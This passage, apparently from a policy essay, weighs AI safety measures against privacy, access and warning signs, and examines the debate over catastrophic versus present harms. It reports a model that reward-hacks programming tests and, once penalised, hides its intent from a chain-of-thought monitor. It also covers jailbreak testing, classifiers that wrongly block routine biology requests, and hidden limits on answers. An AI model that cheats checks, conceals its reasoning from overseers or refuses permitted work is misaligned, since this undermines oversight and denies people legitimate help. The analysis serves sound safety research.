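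Making restrictions temporary is a partial solution. A restriction could expire on a set date unless officials gave public reasons to renew it, and they could drop it early if an open-weight model caught up. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release models in stages to give society time to prepare. The executive order's 30-day limit does less, because it covers only how early the government sees a model, not how long the government can hold it back.

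Another option is to give many more defenders access, but every new user is another possible leak. If each organisation independently had a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. Wide access is safer if the developer keeps the weights and only lets people use the model through accounts, because the developer can then watch for misuse and close the accounts involved.

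Publicly funded computing could make universities and small organisations more independent by letting them run and study large models without renting computers from the companies that dominate the market. But whoever ran the facility would decide who could use it, so a government would need to give up some control over those decisions. More computing also wouldn't settle who should be allowed to use a dangerous model.

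The broadest proposal is societal adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues define as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. They compare it to adapting to climate change as well as cutting emissions. Adaptation can work at three points, which they illustrate with terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid:

- *Avoidance* makes the attack less likely, for example through international agreements on catching and prosecuting the people responsible.
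- *Defence* makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws first.
- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

A backup generator works whether the power failed because of a terrorist with a downloaded model, a foreign army or an ordinary software bug. It protects against present-day harms as well as catastrophes, and nobody has to decide who may use AI. Adaptations like this also preserve the benefits of an AI ability, whereas a model that refuses every question about viruses is less helpful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

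Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a supplement to restrictions. Adaptation can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, while AI abilities can spread within months.

### Conflicts that remain

The hardest cases are AI abilities that spread faster than society can prepare for them. Engineers can often fix a software flaw in days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes much longer. If an open-weight model could design a dangerous pathogen six months after a closed model could, a temporary restriction would probably end before the defences were ready. A longer restriction would work only if governments could stop everyone in the world from publishing such a model. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints.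 Closing every other route to these models would take far more intrusive powers, which a government could use for other purposes.

Restricting a model's release lets its developer keep using it while others can't. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos before any hospital could, and a law that delayed a release by a year would give a developer's staff another year of exclusive use. Sharing the model with several independent groups would reduce that advantage, but each group could misuse or leak it.

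## When do safety measures cost privacy, access or warning signs?

Developers can offer a powerful model to far more people if they monitor its use and block the riskiest requests. But monitoring means examining private conversations, and blocking also stops people who have good reasons to ask. Less obviously, training a model not to produce alarming output may remove the only sign of a deeper fault.

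### Reading private conversations

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, and the company banned the account. Eight months later the user killed eight people, most of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had not told the police because the conversations fell short of its threshold for a report, according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026). The company has since changed its rules and believes it would have reported the messages under the new ones, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), though nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings.

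OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that scans what users write and how they behave, and trained staff who read the conversations it flags. The company bans users it decides are planning violence, though they can appeal. It tells the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" to others, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. Anthropic also reports users. According to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after the company passed on a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

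How long the companies keep conversations depends on the product and on whether software has flagged them. The main rules come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026):

| Conversations | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|
| Personal Claude chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days more |
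| Personal Claude chats flagged for breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and the safety scores for up to 7 |
| Business use of Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days, with temporary exemptions for some customers |
| Business use of OpenAI's models under "zero data retention" | Not at all, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |

Governments can ask for whatever a company has stored. OpenAI (2026) tells officials that it will disclose users' data in response to a valid legal demand, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 government requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Those are small numbers for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But records kept to catch violent people would also help a repressive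 government find its critics.

### One user in a million

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if the danger is rare enough. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and one in a million is planning serious harm. Software catches 99% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff then read the flagged conversations. They report 90% of the real plotters to the police, along with 1% of the innocent people:

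| | Planning serious harm | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by software | 99 | about 100,000 |
| Reported to the police | 89 | about 1,000 |

The software flags about 1,000 innocent people for every real case. The review clears 99% of those innocent people, but the police still receive reports on 11 of them for each plotter. The review also requires strangers to read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people.

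A detector that caught every plotter would find only one more, whereas cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would spare 90,000 people. Reviewers could also demand stronger evidence before calling the police, but they would then miss more real cases.

OpenAI made over 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say how many led to charges or how many conversations they came from, so outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers are more or less accurate than those in the example. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures.

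Two cases show what is at stake on both sides when OpenAI reports a user. A Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean press report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). In Brazil, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son spent 54 days in custody after a report from OpenAI. He denies guilt. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complains that investigators received only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter if they showed how the conversation had developed.

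For now, AI companies largely decide for themselves when to call the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that the deeper failure behind Tumbler Ridge was that Parliament had never set clear rules on what they must do when their systems detect danger.

### Monitoring without human readers

Companies could store less if they checked each message separately and then deleted it, but they could miss an attack that a hacker divides into harmless-looking questions and asks over several days or from several accounts. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping business customers' data for 30 days. Many hospitals, banks and law firms have promised their clients that nobody else will hold their records, so a rule like this can stop them from using the model.

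In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across many conversations. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff can't read the text. Anthropic is introducing a similar option, in which customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

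This protects privacy but makes alarms harder to check. A customer can show OpenAI the conversation to prove that an alarm was false, but a guilty customer won't, and patient confidentiality may prevent an innocent hospital from doing so. OpenAI then has to choose between punishing a customer solely because a program flagged them and ignoring the alarm. If the danger is as rare as in the example, nearly all the alarms will be false.

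Such systems also protect people only from human readers, because software still examines everything. Whoever controls the list of what the software looks for could add political dissent. OpenAI designed the system for business customers, so it doesn't protect people who use ChatGPT at home.

Some loss of privacy is unavoidable, because a person or a program has to examine a conversation to find a plan for violence in it. Much of the rest depends on design choices. A company can detect violence without keeping its error rates secret or setting its own threshold for calling the police. The best compromise available is to delete most conversations quickly, let staff read only the ones that software has flagged, set the reporting threshold in law, and publish how many reports turned out to be mistaken.

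### Blocking researchers along with attackers

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how blocking dangerous requests can limit access to a model's abilities. Fable 5 is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is older and weaker, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

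The safeguards did make misuse harder. Anthropic reported that in one outside test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful hacking requests, even those that used one of 30 publicly known tricks. The company also ran a public competition to find a universal jailbreak, one that would work on any request, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

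The safeguards mainly reduced access for biologists. Silicon Canals reported that the model passed routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate could be much higher in a single profession. If biologists accounted for 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and the safeguards triggered in all 40 and no others, the overall rate would be 4%.

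In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to allow more harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends). By Anthropic's later standard, about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the original classifier diverted could safely have gone to Fable 5. This is the closest figure to a published rate of wrongful refusal, but it doesn't show what share of all harmless biology questions the classifier had stopped.

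Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. This argument is reasonable because biologists could still use Opus 4.8, so they were no worse off than before the launch, while everyone else gained. But it depends on Anthropic narrowing the filter afterwards, and not every later change has made its safeguards narrower. When Fable 5 returned after the US government's export controls, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier was flagging harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

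One of the launch safeguards had a worse flaw, which was that users couldn't see it. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. After protests, including from AI safety experts who usually agree with the company, it apologised and made the limits visible, according to Fortune (2026). Without a notice, a scientist who gets a poor answer may conclude that the model isn't capable of the task and publish a false result, when they could have switched to another tool.

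### Who can get verified access

Developers can reduce wrongful refusals by checking who is asking. For example, security professionals can get access with fewer blocks through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* if they describe their work and prove their identity. Anthropic expanded the three-level program in October and aims to answer applications within seven business days.

The scheme gives several groups less access. Independent researchers and people who hunt for software flaws on their own can get only the lowest level. Anthropic may refuse organisations whose identity it can't confirm, or those in countries where the government could force them to hand over their access. It is also more cautious about suppliers whose main customers are armies, intelligence agencies or the police. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation that applies for the highest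 level, so the government has some influence over which foreign companies can defend themselves with the best tools.

These rules have a sensible purpose, since a stolen or borrowed account would undo the safeguard. But they select people for being easy to verify, which is different from being harmless. The scheme already includes a partial solution, which is that an approved security firm can apply to use the model on a customer's systems and hand over only the finished report or repaired code. A small hospital with no security staff could get help this way without having access to the model.

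Biologists have fewer options. R&D World reports that Anthropic's scheme for life scientists is open by invitation to selected US organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that its scheme is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and that OpenAI's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some beneficial research. A vaccine researcher at a small university in Kenya could be unable to join either scheme, despite posing no more danger than a colleague in Boston.

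Verification also reduces applicants' privacy. They have to identify themselves, and Anthropic's cyber scheme normally requires them to let the company retain their data.

Safety and access inherently conflict for some requests, because the same answer helps both a doctor and a poisoner. Anthropic's examples include live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that researchers developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. No classifier can separate good uses from bad ones if the requests are identical. Blocking questions about mitochondria, however, was a design fault, and Anthropic removed much of it in two months. Developers could reduce the remaining unfairness by publishing how often they wrongly block each profession, and by letting universities or professional bodies in many countries vouch for individuals.

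### Training that hides a fault

Many leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text sometimes reveals things that the answer does not. For example, a model asked to fix some software might write that the tests look difficult and that it could make the program quit before they run. A second model reading that text could raise an alarm even if the finished code looked normal.

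*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Visible reasoning can help with all three, so developers would lose a lot if it stopped being informative.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI showed how a developer could accidentally lose a warning sign. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often stated its plans openly in its written reasoning. A second model, used as a monitor, caught much more of the cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the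 model still cheated often but stopped writing about it, so the monitor could no longer detect most of the misbehaviour.

Some invented rewards show why. Suppose a model earns 1 point if its code passes the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions cheating. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes:

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
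|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating makes open cheating its worst choice, but cheating without saying so still gets more reward than honest work. If the developer fixed the tests so that cheating no longer passed, honest work would get the most reward, and the developer wouldn't have to penalise the reasoning.

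Developers can also make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring without meaning to train on it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can cause this. It also lists causes other researchers have identified, such as reasoning that accidentally leaks into what the grader scores, and reasoning that takes place inside the model without appearing as text.

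Some of the loss may simply come with more capable models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

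Removing an offensive or embarrassing answer can hide a fault in a similar way. Suppose a model insults users because its training has made it generally hostile, like the models that OpenAI trained on bad advice. Its developer could train it to be polite, and complaints would stop. But the model might still write insecure code, and the developer would have lost the most noticeable symptom. Much the same happened when Anthropic gave its cheating model safety training on conversations, and the model stayed misaligned when it worked on its own.

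A filter between the model and the user would also stop the insults, but without changing the model. The developer could keep the unfiltered answers from its own tests, which wouldn't require storing more of users' conversations. Engineers could then look for the cause and check whether a proposed fix also improved the code. Similarly, developers could use visible reasoning to detect faults but never to calculate rewards.

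Outsiders would still need to know whether this was working. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions for monitoring a model's visible reasoning and proposes a measure that developers could publish for each. The final condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail if the monitor is too weak or colludes with the model it is watching. If several measures get worse at once, the earliest failed condition in the chain indicates where the problem began.

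Developers can avoid the design mistake of penalising a model for revealing its faults. The loss of warning signs as models get better at reasoning silently is closer to an inherent conflict, because that ability seems to come with the improvements that make models useful.

Reasoning that is left alone will also sometimes contain things a company would rather not publish. The company could show users a summary while its monitors read the original. But a summary written to avoid embarrassment might have left out Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions.

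## Does attention to catastrophe take attention from present harms?

Measures against catastrophe can reduce people's privacy and access. Some critics think that merely talking about catastrophe also does harm. They argue that warnings of extinction draw money, research and lawmaking away from people AI has already harmed, and that AI companies benefit.

### The case against talking about extinction

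In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start from the premise that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose among them. They add that rules designed to stop a rogue superintelligence could hinder other goals. For example, limits on publishing models might make it harder to inspect them or to prevent monopolies. By contrast, they believe that work on known harms doesn't hinder the prevention of extinction and may well help.

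That last claim is too strong. Penalising a model's visible misbehaviour can remove the only sign of a deeper fault, so a careless fix for a present harm can make a catastrophe harder to prevent.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the arithmetic behind some of the warnings. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, may multiply a small chance of extinction by the number of people who could otherwise live. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8 lives on average. If 10 million billion people might live in the future, it saves 10 million, and few projects that help only people alive now could match that. Loi and colleagues reply that nobody can measure such probabilities and that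 the calculation can't account for human rights.

This is a good objection to that calculation, but many people who worry about AI don't rely on the calculation. A 1% chance that AI will kill everyone alive already means 80 million deaths on average, without counting future generations, though the 1% is a guess.

Loi and colleagues also explain why a focus on extinction might suit companies. The fear of losing control of AI never costs a company anything as long as AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore look responsible by funding research on extinction while it avoids accountability for harms such as discrimination. This argument was more convincing before 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models temporarily and OpenAI shelved another over safety concerns.

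People with ties to AI companies also make the opposite case. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Meta donates to the Brookings Institution, the American think tank that published *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). This commentary recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because resources are limited and superintelligence seems remote.

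Brookings's ranking of present harms above catastrophic risks depended on a forecast. In July 2025, it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By November 2026, agents at Google DeepMind were choosing and running experiments for the next Gemini. Present harms may still deserve more effort, but it is now much harder to argue that there is plenty of time to deal with catastrophic risks.

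Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI seem to disagree more about forecasts than about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments in interviews from one popular podcast. They found that the two sides differed mainly over what will happen and what causes what. New evidence could therefore change some people's priorities, even if the best-known speakers don't change their minds.

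Brauner and Chan reply that present harms and catastrophes have common root causes. This answers only part of the objection, because a funder can still spend everything on a remedy that helps with just one of the two problems. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend separating judgements about particular risks from the politics of risk. The danger of extinction could be real, and a company could still use it to distract from present harms. To find out whether attention to catastrophe has displaced attention to present harms, researchers have to look separately at public concern, research effort and government capacity.

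### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect participants' answers.

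Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Compared with the control group, people who had read about existential threats changed their ratings of *immediate* harms as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | AI's capability to cause them (5-point scale) | Likelihood (10-point scale) | Impact (10-point scale) |
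|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | +0.18 | Not asked | Not asked |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Not asked | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But only one result in the table, the drop of 0.42 in May, suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

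This failure to find an effect is stronger evidence than the one in Wright's railway study, which was weak. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in May is very unlikely in that sample. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

These findings can't show what happens to budgets or laws, because participants didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. A participant can rate both discrimination and extinction 9 out of 10, but an agency that moves 5 of its 20 discrimination staff to biological weapons has only 15 left working on discrimination. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas ministers and legislators may hear from the same advisers for years.

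Loi and colleagues give an example of such influence. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the funder had access, but Loi and colleagues don't identify any measure against present harms that the Senate dropped as a result.

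Campaigners who fear a catastrophe may even have reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about harms closer to their lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

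### What researchers work on

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* covers 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,959 used only ethics terms, 2,874 only safety terms, and 609 both. If work on catastrophe were crowding out work on present harms, one might expect safety papers to outnumber ethics papers, so these counts are evidence against crowding out. The evidence is weak because two of the conferences specialise in ethics and the study left out the preprints in which much safety research appears.

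Paper counts also don't measure money. Loi and colleagues, citing a 2023 forum post, report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. Ethics researchers lost out only if the funder would otherwise have given them some of that money. Loi and colleagues also looked at job adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025, and saw fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. The adverts bear more directly on whether work on catastrophe displaces work on present harms, because a company that hires for one team could have hired for the other. But they came from a single month, and the paper gives no counts.

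The evidence that researchers in the two fields ignore each other is stronger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted their 3,555 papers by how much each engaged with the other field's ideas and combined them with its own field's. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 treated a problem as belonging to both fields, and 32 attacked the other field's position.

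The "disengaged" papers include those that cite the other field in passing, as about a fifth of all the ethics papers and a third of the safety papers did. Disengagement is also not necessarily a fault, since a study of bias in hiring software, for example, has no particular need to discuss extinction.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, did the sorting, and the researchers checked 272 of its decisions. Their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on combining ideas, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Those figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher figures don't reflect independent judgements.

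The check was also much better at finding papers wrongly placed in the small groups than papers wrongly left out. The researchers read every paper the model put in a small group, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it classified as disengaged. If 1% of those, or about 34 papers, connected the fields, a random sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time. Adding them would raise the number of bridging papers from 59 to 93. The fields would still be largely separate, but the exact count isn't reliable.

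The fields have plenty to work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, as with governance, they often approach the same problem from different directions:

| Shared problem | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether results are fair to different groups | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Transparency | Explanations that people can use to challenge a decision | Understanding a model's internal workings well enough to control it |
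| Training data | Illegal or abusive content, intellectual property | What models memorise and how well they generalise |
| Open-weight models | Who controls AI and who can afford it | Misuse |

Teams that work separately can cause harm. The paper cites research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models biased against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would have judged those methods successful.

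*Mind the Gap!* found that 83.1% of co-author links joined researchers in the same camp, safety or ethics. The separation is real but not enormous. After five steps from one co-author to the next, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

The study also calls the connections between the camps fragile, because 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from a few people having many co-authors and would exist without any divide. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields, so many researchers evidently know something about both, even if few papers connect them in depth.

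### What left the British institute's remit

A government body has a fixed staff and a written remit, so it is a better place to check whether concern about catastrophe displaces work on present harms. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early evaluations: abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse; effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination; the security of AI systems; and loss of control.

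On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

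Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in the same department were dealing with bias. A ministerial statement that day, recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), said the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which named discrimination as something to test for. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still planned to address such harms in any meaningful way. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, so it is no longer in the department that Kyle said would handle bias.

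The AI Security Institute kept its work on loss of control. *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: hacking, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, society's resilience, and AI's influence on people. Several of these cover present harms. Fraud and sexual abuse images already hurt people, and manipulation by a chatbot can too.

This case gives the charge some support, because a body that had planned to study both discrimination and loss of control dropped its work on discrimination and kept loss of control. But ministers justified the change on grounds of national security, crime and economic growth, and the new work they announced was mostly on crime, so discrimination lost its place largely to other present harms. It is also unclear whether Britain would have created a well-funded institute to test AI models for bias if nobody had been worried about catastrophe.

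### Laws that both camps supported

Richards and colleagues noticed that leading AI ethics researchers had not signed the 2023 statement that called extinction risk a global priority. Someone who wanted discrimination to come first had reason not to sign, because signing meant accepting a claim about priorities. A law is easier to agree on because it can include provisions that each side wants.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act had three sponsors with different interests. Encode began as a youth campaign against risk-scoring algorithms in bail decisions, Economic Security Action California works on concentrated economic power, and the Secure AI Project works on severe risks from AI. The Act gave people worried about catastrophe published safety frameworks and incident reports, and it gave people worried about corporate power protection for some whistleblowers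 and a plan for a public computing cluster. The bargain was uneven, though, because the Act does little about everyday harms.

The two camps also joined forces in 2025 to block a Republican proposal in Congress that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. Civil rights groups, child-safety campaigners and AI safety organisations all objected, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. The vote preserved the state rules on matters such as deepfakes and automated hiring that groups focused on present harms wanted to keep, and it left room for the frontier model laws, sought by groups focused on catastrophe, that California and New York adopted later that year. The camps could cooperate without agreeing on which harms mattered more, because both needed the states to be free to act.
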